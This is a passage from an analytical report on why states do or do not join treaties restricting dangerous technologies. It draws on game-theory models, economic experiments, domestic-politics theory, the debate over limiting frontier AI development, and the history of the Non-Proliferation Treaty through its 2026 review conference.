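Patience makes a universal agreement possible without guaranteeing it. In the first example, when δ is between 0.6 and about 0.74, an endless series of three-member agreements is also an equilibrium, and the outcome depends on what states expect. Karp and Sakamoto call the expectations that support a large agreement "sober optimism". States must think a large agreement likely enough that they refuse to settle for a medium-sized one, but unlikely enough that no state leaves a large agreement in the hope of free riding on the next.

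This punishment is hard to believe in because it would also hurt the states imposing it. If one state left, 189 governments would have to respond by ending a nearly universal ban that is still worth 746 points to each of them.

A minimum participation clause works as a similar threat, made before the treaty starts. Suppose that the treaty in the first example takes effect only when 100 states have joined. With 100 members, each member would get 390 and each outsider 400, so every state would still prefer to be outside. But if exactly 99 others have joined, a state that stays out gets nothing, because the treaty does not take effect. Participation can rise to whatever number the clause sets, including 190. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why states that want to free ride would accept such a clause.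 In their model, states choose the minimum before deciding whether to join, and the minimum they choose sustains a partial coalition.

A clause that keeps a treaty from taking effect until a set number of states ratify it works only if the others would give up when they fall short. If 189 states have ratified a treaty that requires 190, they lose a great deal by waiting, and the last state may expect them to go ahead without it. Supporters of the nuclear test ban have kept to their rule that 44 specific states must ratify it, but the states that refused got most of the benefit anyway, because most testing stopped. They went without the inspections that the treaty would have brought, but some of them may not have wanted inspections.

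The clause also does not keep states in the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end just because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty says otherwise. In the example, any of the 190 members could therefore ratify, wait for the treaty to take effect, and then leave to gain its 6 points. To prevent this, drafters would have to make the treaty lapse when membership fell, which reintroduces the threat to end it.

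Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, studied how long a treaty lasts. In their model, as described in Harstad's lecture notes, countries both limit their emissions and invest in green technology. If the treaty fixes both, at most three countries join. If it fixes only emissions and its members choose its length, many more may join, sometimes all.

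Countries invest little in green technology under a short treaty because the next negotiation is close, and a country with plenty of the technology can expect the others to demand deeper cuts from it then. If one country refuses to join, the others expect it back soon, so they sign a treaty for a single period and wait. Investment collapses in the meantime, which hurts the country that refused along with everyone else. This threat gives countries a reason to join, and it is believable because waiting is the best choice for the countries that make it.

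The conditions for full participation are demanding. With 190 countries, δ must be at least 0.979, and green technology must be neither too expensive nor too cheap compared with consuming less energy. Fixing the treaty's length in advance reduces membership to three countries. For a weapon, the nearest equivalent might be that members of a one-year ban keep their laboratories staffed, which would make the ban worth less to an outsider. Nobody seems to have shown that this would be enough to persuade a reluctant state to join.

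All these models leave out governments' domestic reasons for signing. They also leave out the penalties that members could impose on states that refuse, which would lower the payoff from staying out.

### Avoiding a catastrophe in the laboratory

In the basic game, each state that joins adds the same small amount to everyone's safety. But some dangers have a threshold, and restraint does little good until there is enough to prevent a catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether such a threshold makes people cooperate.

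They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. The researchers did not tell the students that the game was about climate change.

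An equal share is 15 chips, which costs €6. If a student trusts the other nine to contribute their shares, contributing too prevents a loss of €15, so free riding would leave the student worse off. But a student who expects the group to fall far short has no reason to contribute. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player wants to contribute if enough others will.

Ten groups played this version. In the other three versions, the students contributed before learning the size of the loss, the threshold, or both. A spinning wheel then picked a loss between €10 and €20, or a threshold between 100 and 200 chips.

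| What the students did not know | Average target proposed | Average pledge per student | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151.9 | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss | 149.1 | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166.3 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167.0 | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation broke down when the students did not know the threshold, but uncertainty about the loss made almost no difference. With the threshold unknown, they proposed higher targets but contributed about half as much, and around four in five contributed less than they had pledged. In 16 of the 20 groups without a known threshold, the total was too low to have any chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

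Uncertainty about the threshold turned the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to each student, or €0.20 including the chip's ordinary benefit. A chip costing €1 therefore returned €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the student who bought it.

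By the same arithmetic, a student would still gain by buying the last expensive chip if the range of possible thresholds were less than about 16 chips wide, so some uncertainty is tolerable. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. Even an uncertain threshold seems to produce more cooperation than no threshold, according to a review of these experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

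Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the threshold is known, "nature herself enforces an agreement". The experiments support him, but the students had equal resources and faced equal losses, which made their problem easier than the one governments face. Two groups that knew the threshold still failed, and in each a single student had contributed far less than promised. They were the only two of the 200 students who knew the threshold to do this, but the same one-in-a-hundred rate of refusal would make agreement among 190 states unlikely.

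If any single state could use a technology to destroy the rest, the threshold is known in one sense, because every state must hold back. If all governments believed this, none could hope to free ride. But they are likely to disagree about how dangerous the technology is and how much of it the world can tolerate, which makes their situation more like that of the students who failed.

### When inspection is the problem

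A state may refuse an agreement even if it does not intend to free ride or cheat. Arms control usually requires some way to check compliance, and letting inspectors in can be dangerous. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this danger is the main reason states keep paying for arms races they would be better off without.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. To deter cheating, the monitor's chance of detecting arming has to reach some minimum, which is higher if the first state could arm quickly or would gain a lot by it. But the openness that raises this chance may also reveal where the first state is weak. If the chance exceeds some maximum, the monitor would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

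If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could add inspectors until cheating became pointless. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that the fear of secret cheating, commonly thought to keep states out of arms control, explains little by itself, since a state could remove that fear by admitting inspectors. An explanation also has to account for why states refuse to admit them.

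Iraq, for example, had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. The office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. To confirm that the programmes were over, inspectors had to question its staff and search his palaces, which would have revealed how to attack him. He had good reason to worry, because the United States was helping his opponents and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

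Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war. Their claim about inspections is easier to accept than their claim about the war, because a government that was already trying to overthrow Saddam might have found another reason to invade.

The arms treaties signed between the world wars fit the argument better. Spies could count battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, so the great powers limited them without inspections. Japan showed that small excesses in tonnage could escape notice, but governments thought these mattered little. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, partly because a factory could switch quickly from commercial aircraft to bombers. France insisted on inspections, and Britain refused. British officials feared that inspectors would discover how low Britain's military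 stocks had fallen, and that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

Better technology can relax the tradeoff between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. Talks to freeze American and Soviet missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos. The later treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered mobile launchers that satellites could miss. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

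How intrusive inspections must be also depends partly on what a treaty restricts. Plants that make the material for nuclear bombs are large, few and hard to disguise, so inspectors can watch them without touring many military bases. Turning that material into a bomb is quick, small-scale work that a state can pass off as testing ordinary explosives, so a ban on this step alone would require far more intrusive inspections. Technologies with both civilian and military uses tend to pose the same problem. An outside body could inspect and report only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust it to keep their secrets.

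Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This makes their cases important, but they traced the influence of the danger of inspections only in particular negotiations, not across all arming in those periods, so the figure does not show that this danger caused most of the spending.

### Free riders and racers

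Some states are free riders, which keep developing a technology even when they are certain that everyone else has stopped. Others are in a race, as in Bostrom's example of the Manhattan Project, and would gladly stop if they could be sure their rivals would too. Both kinds refuse to stop, so they look alike from outside.

Suppose that two rivals are in a race. If both stop, each gets 4 points. If both continue, each gets 2. A state that continues while its rival stops gets 3, and the one that stopped gets 0. Unlike a free rider, each does better by stopping if the other stops. If a state thinks its rival will stop with probability p, stopping is the better choice when

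4p > 3p + 2(1 − p),

which means that p must be more than two-thirds. Now suppose that falling behind is a disaster, and the state that stops alone gets −10. It would then have to be more than 92 percent sure of its rival. With nine rivals, any one of which could leave it behind, even a 99 percent chance that each will stop is not enough, because the chance that all nine do is only about 91 percent.

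A more dangerous technology can make a race harder to stop, even when every government in it wants to stop. Each government needs more certainty that the others will stop too, and may be unable to get it without inspections it considers unsafe. Better verification could end such a race, since no state in it wants to be the only one still building. Verification would do little about a free rider, which already believes the others have stopped and will join them only if it gains something by joining or loses something by staying out.

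Governments may not know whether a state is staying out because it is afraid or because it wants to free ride. Threatening penalties can make a frightened state more determined to arm, while assurances can make free riding more comfortable. Governments can test a state's motives by offering it inspections that protect its secrets, along with proof that its rivals have stopped. A state that still refuses probably wants the technology for itself.

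## How do domestic politics shape a government's consent?

In the participation game, each state is a single player with one set of payoffs. But real governments answer to legislatures, companies, armed forces and voters, and a restriction would help some of these groups and hurt others.

### Who bothers to lobby

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat much larger ones. Lobbying is a public good for everyone on the same side, because those who contributed nothing share in any success.

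Suppose a ban would cost a technology's only producer $500 million and give each of 100 million citizens $10, for a net gain to the country of $500 million. If spending $1 million on lobbying lowers the chance of the ban by one percentage point, it saves the firm $5 million on average. If a citizen spends $20 worth of time on a letter that raises the chance of the ban by one in a million, the letter is worth $1,000 to the citizens together, but only a thousandth of a cent to its writer.

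Even if the ban were worth $10,000 to each citizen, perhaps because it removed a small risk of death, the letter would still be worth only one cent to its writer.

Companies can free ride on each other too. If ten firms shared the $500 million loss equally, the same campaign would save each of them $500,000, so none would pay $1 million for it alone. But ten firms can agree to split the cost much more easily than 100 million people can.

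According to Econlib, Olson argued that large groups can act, but that their organisers have to give people some incentive to join. A professional association, for instance, can offer its members insurance. People also campaign against weapons out of moral conviction, which a theory of self-interest alone does not explain well.

### Campaigners and companies on the same side

Moral campaigners sometimes have allies motivated by money. The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists openly supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they shut their legal competitors for the day.

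Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) sets out the fuller version of the theory, in which campaigners give politicians a respectable reason to act, businesses help pay for the politics, and neither is enough alone. The businesses also care about the details of the rule. Bootleggers, for example, would have opposed a ban on drinking on Sundays, because they wanted less competition, not less drinking.

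The 1977 Clean Air Act required costly scrubbers at every new coal-fired power station, even one that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed this. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States did too, because cleaner western coal lost much of its advantage. In the early 1990s, rules to protect the northern spotted owl restricted logging on 320,000 acres owned by the timber company Weyerhaeuser, but also closed more than five million acres of federal forest. Timber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's profit for the first quarter of 1992 rose 81 percent to $86.6 million.

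Such alliances are easy to find after the fact, since almost any rule benefits some company. Yandle himself wrote that once one knows the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere. So a company that profits from a rule may not have caused it. The examples do show that a restriction can have powerful supporters in business, as the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals eventually did.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to limit greenhouse gases, also had business supporters, but the United States never ratified it. Natural gas stood to gain at the expense of coal, and the head of Enron's renewable energy division endorsed President Clinton's climate plan, which included $3.6 billion in tax credits. Shell left an industry coalition that opposed the protocol.

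### Two negotiations at once

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described a leader in international talks as playing at two tables, one with foreign governments and the other with domestic legislators, officials and interest groups. The leader needs a deal that both groups will accept. A country's "win-set" is Putnam's term for the agreements that could win approval at home. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

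Domestic approval of a treaty can take forms other than a democratic vote. In 1930, for example, Japanese officials interpreted their constitution as giving the military a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty.

The rule for approving a treaty affects both whether there is a deal and who gains from it. For example, a senate of 100 members might have to approve a cut in their country's weapons. The first member will accept a cut of up to 1 percent, the second up to 2 percent, and so on to the last, who will accept 100 percent. If a treaty needs 51 votes, the largest cut that can pass is 50 percent. If it needs 67, the largest is 34 percent. A rival that insists on at least 40 percent can make a deal under the first rule but not the second.

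But if the rival would settle for 20 percent, the stricter rule helps the negotiator, who can truthfully say that the senate would reject anything above 34 percent. American officials used this argument in the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, when they warned the Panamanians that the treaty would need the votes of at least 67 senators.

A leader may also promise something in good faith and then fail to get it approved, which Putnam called involuntary defection. This can look the same as cheating to other governments, and a leader who never meant to keep the promise can blame the legislature. A state deciding whether to disarm therefore has to judge its rival's domestic politics as well as its rival's intentions.

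Foreign pressure can help a leader adopt a policy that some officials at home already want. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national output, and the United States agreed to stop holding down domestic oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority within each government had already wanted the policy that foreigners demanded. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant in public but, according to his closest advisers, "let himself be pushed". Similarly, a rival's offer to stop developing a weapon could strengthen officials who already wanted to stop. Leaders can also win over opponents by offering them something else. *The Ratification Premium*, on arms control, argues that even presidents with a reputation as doves can escape domestic constraints by making deals with other elites.

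### The Senate's terms for Kyoto

About four months before the Kyoto conference, the U.S. Senate set two conditions for signing a climate agreement. Under *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd-Hagel resolution after its two main sponsors, the United States should not sign an agreement that required new emission limits from developed countries unless developing countries also had to make new commitments in the same period. It also should not sign one that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution passed 95 to 0, with five senators not voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997).

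Negotiators could not meet the first condition without abandoning the basis of the talks. Governments had agreed in 1995 that this round would impose no new commitments on developing countries, including China and India. The American win-set therefore did not overlap with what the developing countries had already secured. Supporters of the resolution meant it as a clear signal of the Senate's basic conditions, according to *Senate Report 105-54*, but the exemption survived.

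The resolution was nonbinding, but ratification needed a two-thirds vote. The Clinton administration said it would not send the protocol to the Senate until developing countries made commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*.

In Putnam's framework, negotiators who knew for certain what their legislatures would accept would never propose a deal that was bound to fail. The Clinton administration had been told about as plainly as possible what its legislature would accept, and it went ahead anyway. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2020) offers one explanation. It models politicians seeking re-election, who may prefer a weak treaty, one that their country may or may not comply with, because it sharpens the difference between them and their opponents in a way that helps them win. Clinton could not run again,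 though his vice-president could. It is hard to know whether this was the motive in 1997, but the theory shows how a government can gain from signing a treaty even if its country never carries it out.

Byrd-Hagel is better evidence that legislatures matter than that they distort the national interest. The senators warned of lost jobs and higher energy costs. They also objected that exempt countries' emissions were growing quickly and could overtake developed countries' by 2015. A unified state worried about free riders would have raised the same objection. Lobbyists may have influenced some of the 95 votes, but the vote alone does not show that a narrow interest blocked something most Americans wanted.

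### Treaties that bind the next government

Some leaders want a treaty because they distrust whoever will govern after them. *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) models parties that take turns in power. Each party values public money more when it is in office and can choose how to spend it. The party in power would therefore like future governments to pay for cutting pollution while it spends on its own projects. The next government reasons the same way, so the cuts keep getting postponed.

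Governments that may lose power tend to favor the present over the future, which economists call present bias. Harstad and Kessler measure it with β, which is 1 when there is no bias and smaller when the bias is stronger. The bias is stronger when power changes hands more often or the parties disagree more about spending. A treaty that takes effect next year lets today's government commit its successors without bearing any of the burden itself, which gives it a reason to join that the basic participation game leaves out.

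Let r be the harm that a unit of a country's pollution does to each other country, as a fraction of the harm it does at home. If members choose their cuts to suit the whole group, an agreement of m countries is stable when

m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/r²).

With no bias, this gives the familiar maximum of three countries. With β at 0.5 and r at 0.1, it gives ten. But if pollution harms every country equally, so that r is 1, the maximum is still three however strong the bias. For all 190 countries to join with β at 0.5, r would have to be below about half a percent, meaning a country's pollution would have to do more than 200 times as much harm at home as in any other single country.

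Harstad and Kessler also consider a treaty with a fixed duty that does not grow as more countries join. With β at 0.5, every country would sign a treaty that required up to three times the effort it would make alone, even if the harm were fully global. But with 190 countries, the best effort for all of them together would be 380 times what each would make alone. Universal participation is possible mainly because the treaty requires so little by comparison.

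The Ramsar Convention on Wetlands fits this second version well. It took effect in 1975 with 23 countries and now has 172. Each new member must protect at least one wetland in its territory, but older members don't take on larger duties when a new one joins, so the basic game cannot explain why countries keep joining. Democracies are also more likely than autocracies to join environmental treaties. The theory predicts this if power changes hands more often in democracies, though other explanations are possible.

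The result depends on the treaty being harder to escape than an ordinary law. If a government could commit its successors without a treaty, the effect would disappear. Too much present bias also undermines compliance, because a government gains from breaking the treaty before it is punished. A successor may also be able to withdraw, as Canada did from the Kyoto Protocol after ratifying it.

For dangerous technologies, this way of gaining members works best when an agreement has the least need for them. A government might join a treaty on laboratory safety to protect its people from its successor. But when a technology threatens everyone about equally, r is close to 1, and unstable politics adds few members to a demanding agreement.

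Some also argue that politicians' short horizons are a reason to leave technology to companies. Tabarrok (2024), in the discussion of *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, gives the example of a retiring farmer, who has no reason to exhaust the soil because that would lower the price of the farm. An official about to leave office has nothing similar to sell. This is a good argument about damage to the farm itself, but it is much weaker if the farmer could also ruin everyone else's land, because the sale price would not reflect that damage.

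### Would voters give up better AI?

The physicist Steven Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that domestic politics would defeat a lasting limit on frontier AI even if governments negotiated one. Nuclear restraint required most countries to give up a weapon, which was an abstract loss for many of them. Limits on AI would require people to give up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development, higher crop yields and economic growth. Koonin expects opposition from oncologists, farmers, software developers, teachers and eventually every patient, and he thinks these groups are too broad and vocal for any administration to resist indefinitely.

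Olson's logic implies the opposite. A patient who might get a better diagnosis in ten years has little reason to lobby today, and millions of such patients are unlikely to organise. Koonin uses this logic himself when he argues that climate agreements disappoint because their costs fall on identifiable groups now, while their benefits are spread thinly and arrive late. The benefits of future AI are also spread thinly. His conclusion may still be right, but mainly because AI developers and their investors would lose a great deal from limits and know exactly what they would lose.

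Many of the benefits he lists also come from systems that already exist. He distinguishes between regulating the use of AI and regulating its development, and a limit on training more capable systems would leave today's diagnostic tools in place. People would give up later improvements to those tools. That loss would become more visible, and the politics harder, if countries outside the agreement kept improving theirs.

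Yandle's cases suggest that some companies might profit from a limit, which is another difficulty for Koonin. Weyerhaeuser gained when timber became scarce, and a company with a leading AI system might gain if nobody could train a better one. More often, a company would prefer a rule that slowed only its competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, feared that rules built around testing and mitigation would produce a pause that didn't apply to the big companies that most needed to stop. Disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI. An alliance between companies and campaigners could therefore get a law passed that does little to restrict frontier AI.

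Critics have used public choice to make opposite predictions about a pause. Koonin expects political pressure to end one. Marginal Revolution's *The permanent pause?* responded to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. It complained that the letter ignored political economy and cited the Washington saying that nothing is so permanent as the temporary. The better prediction probably depends on who profits while the pause lasts. Yandle observed that a regulation is hard to reform once it has beneficiaries, because they will defend it. A pause could therefore outlive its purpose if it made some established companies richer, but would be under attack from the start if it cost every company money.

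Companies can also pressure governments by threatening to move. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes how firms can share the gains from moving with countries that offer lighter rules, as technology companies have done by bringing jobs and exports to Ireland. Governments can write rules that favour local firms over foreign ones. Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmented regulation with occasional bursts of cooperation. They offer a theory of how companies and governments behave, and do not measure how much AI companies lobby or how often they succeed.

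### What people want and what governments have done

Koonin considers whether public hostility to AI could sustain limits on development. He argues that American critics overwhelmingly object to its energy use and to how companies and governments use it in hiring, policing and the media. In his view, they are not asking the United States to give up its lead. He cites no survey to support these claims.

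A poll to test his claim would need separate questions about use and development, and a question about whether people would still want limits if China had none. Even a large majority would not determine what a government does, because a poll counts a mild preference the same as one that would change a person's vote. If a ban would cost one firm $500 million and give 100 million citizens $10 each, the citizens would win any poll, but the firm could still block the ban.

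Public concern has at least reached legislators. Koonin counts about 370 AI-related measures introduced in American state legislatures in 2026. But introducing a bill is easy for a politician, and California's and New York's laws on frontier developers require transparency and safety measures but do not cap what the developers may build.

The federal government mostly moved the other way. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI standards. In December, he issued an order that sought to override state AI laws, and in March 2026 his administration urged Congress to set a single national standard. But some of his senior economic advisers argued that companies should release frontier models only after showing that they were safe.

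An executive order in June 2026 showed the influence of that argument. It set up a voluntary system for AI companies to share their models with federal evaluators, with a clause stating that it did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

Koonin presents the order as part of a broader resistance to oversight. The order only modestly supports his argument about beneficial applications, since Trump's stated reason was to stay ahead, not to serve patients or farmers. If that was his real reason, he was acting more like a racer than a free rider, and credible limits on China might have changed his decision. But a president who wanted to protect American companies from regulation could have given the same reason.

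## How often have states agreed to give up a technology?

Despite free riding and domestic opposition, governments have repeatedly agreed to do without certain weapons. The five treaties below are open to every state, and three have about 190 members, nearly all the states in the world.

| Treaty | Members | Notable non-parties | What members gave up | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
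| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 191, counting North Korea | India, Israel, Pakistan | Acquiring nuclear weapons, except for five states that already had them | International inspectors, in the states without nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nearly 190 | Egypt, Israel | Developing, making and keeping biological weapons | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 193 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | All chemical weapons, including existing stocks | International inspectors |
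| Ottawa treaty (1997) | 162 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel | Anti-personnel landmines, including existing stocks | Members report on themselves, and campaigners monitor them |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | Over 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states and all of NATO | Having, hosting or threatening to use nuclear weapons | Mostly the inspectors of the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The count for the Non-Proliferation Treaty comes from the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and the count for the Ottawa treaty comes from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

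Most members of these treaties gave up weapons they had never had. Only eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared a stockpile, and by 2023, when the United States finished, those eight had destroyed everything they declared. Joining the nuclear ban treaty required much less sacrifice, because nearly all its members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

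The Biological Weapons Convention has many members, but membership is weak evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty, joined, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Members later spent about a decade negotiating a system of inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft (Ryan 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*).

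### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has two classes of members. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a bomb before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire one, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, the five promise to help them with peaceful nuclear technology and to work toward disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline for it. Many governments called this unfair at the time. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* quotes Argentina calling it "the disarmament of the disarmed".

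The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably could not have set equal terms, since no nuclear power was ready to disarm. France and China stayed out until 1992 even though the treaty let them keep their weapons. Countries without the bomb mainly gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build one. If most of these countries wanted a bomb only because a rival might build one, they were in an arms race rather than free riding, and a treaty with inspectors could give each of them the assurance it needed to stop.

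The United States came to want a universal treaty for a similar reason. After China tested its first bomb in October 1964, President Johnson appointed a group of senior advisers, the Gilpatric committee, to consider how to respond. *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin 2015) covers American policy since 1945, and Gavin argues in a separate study that the committee's controversial advice helped prepare the way for the treaty. Miller (2015) explains the change by a fear of nuclear dominoes. As long as American officials thought they could confine the bomb to a few friendly states, they could be selective about who got it. Once they believed that each new nuclear power would lead to others, they had to oppose all of them, including allies.

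Accepting inspections was a large concession. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls this degree of control by an international body unprecedented for a voluntary agreement, and attributes it to a strong belief that nuclear war was unacceptably dangerous. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or more. But the treaty does not require the United States or the other four nuclear powers to accept inspections. The states that accepted them had no bombs to hide, so they faced much less of the conflict between openness and military secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

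Only four states have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Sudan, independent since 2011, has no nuclear programme. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons, but this did not violate the treaty because they had never consented to it. India objected that the treaty allowed some members to have nuclear weapons but not others, and Pakistan would not give up the bomb while India was free to build one.

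According to Bell's (2023) review of research on American policy, the United States responded to these refusals by striking deals to keep the arsenals of Israel, Pakistan and South Africa out of public view. An undeclared bomb puts less pressure on neighbours to respond than a tested one, so even a holdout could limit the damage by keeping its weapons hidden. Pakistan and India both tested openly in 1998. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty in 1991.

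### How voluntary was membership?

States joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty by ordinary signature and ratification, but the United States pressed reluctant states to sign. Gavin describes how Washington used "strategies of inhibition" on friends as well as enemies, combining treaties, alliances and security guarantees with sanctions and preventive military action. Bell lists West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the governments that the United States coerced or persuaded to abandon nuclear programmes.

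A security guarantee is a promise to defend another country. It should reduce that country's need for a nuclear weapon, but a cautious government may still want one in case its ally fails to come. ISSF, an online forum for research on international security, reports in a review that 12 of 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Some of them, including West Germany and South Korea, hosted large numbers of American troops and nuclear weapons.

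Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied West Germany's interest in the bomb from 1954 to 1969. He concludes that a protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. A rough calculation shows why the threat can work where the promise alone fails. Say that full protection is worth 10 points a year, that an American guarantee is 70 percent reliable and so worth 7, and that a bomb costs 20 points, takes five years to build and then protects its owner fully. Over 15 years:

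- With the guarantee and no bomb, the ally gets 15 × 7 = 105.
- If it builds a bomb and keeps the guarantee in the meantime, it gets 5 × 7 + 10 × 10 − 20 = 115.
- If the guarantee ends when it starts building, it gets 10 × 10 − 20 = 80.

Whether the ally builds the bomb depends on whether its protector will tolerate it. The protector's threat to withdraw its security guarantee works because the ally would be unprotected during the five years it needs to build a bomb. The threat would be weaker against a country that could build one in a few months, and useless against a country that had no guarantee to lose.

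West Germany's consent was legally sound because a threat to stop defending a country is not a threat of force, which would void a treaty. In public choice terms, it was also an exchange, since West Germany got protection in return for its restraint. Buchanan and Tullock's reading of agreement as evidence of mutual gain is harder to apply here. West Germany may have been better off with the treaty than without an ally, but that doesn't show it was better off than if nobody had proposed the treaty.

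Researchers disagree about how much pressure contributed to the success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, Rebecca Davis Gibbons traces the effort to recruit and keep members. According to an account of the book by NTI, a nuclear security organisation, she dates this effort to 1965, when both superpowers realised that the spread of nuclear weapons threatened them. Miller reviews the book largely favourably in an H-Diplo roundtable (2024), but thinks she understates American coercion, especially at the 1995 conference, where members indefinitely extended the treaty's original 25-year term.

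Most of the treaty's members had no serious nuclear programme and probably needed little pressure to join. Pressure mattered for the few that could have built a bomb, and the treaty's value depended largely on them. Without West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, the treaty could still have had 180 members but might have had very little effect.

### North Korea leaves

The treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and it must say what those events are. Three months is short compared with the 86 international agreements in a sample that Finke cites, about seven in ten of which had a notice period of more than four months.

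North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors found that its account of how much plutonium it had made did not match their samples. It announced its withdrawal the following year, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it said it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

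According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate, so the country is still among the 191 parties. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, instead calls North Korea the only country ever to withdraw. It adds that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That is true of North Korea only because it left before its first test. While still a member, it ran its reactor and separated its first plutonium from the fuel, so the ban on acquiring a bomb did not stop it from getting close to one.

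Still, the exit did not lead to the chain of departures that officials had feared in the 1960s. South Korea and Japan, the two neighbours with the most reason to respond, stayed in the treaty and under American protection.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. They failed to agree on one in 2015, in 2022, and at the conference that ended on 22 May 2026. The United States blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked the 2022 document over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied.

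The main obstacle to consensus at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a paragraph saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats present, cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran refused, and objected that an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites was gone. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and never put the text forward for adoption. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural decision on improving future reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

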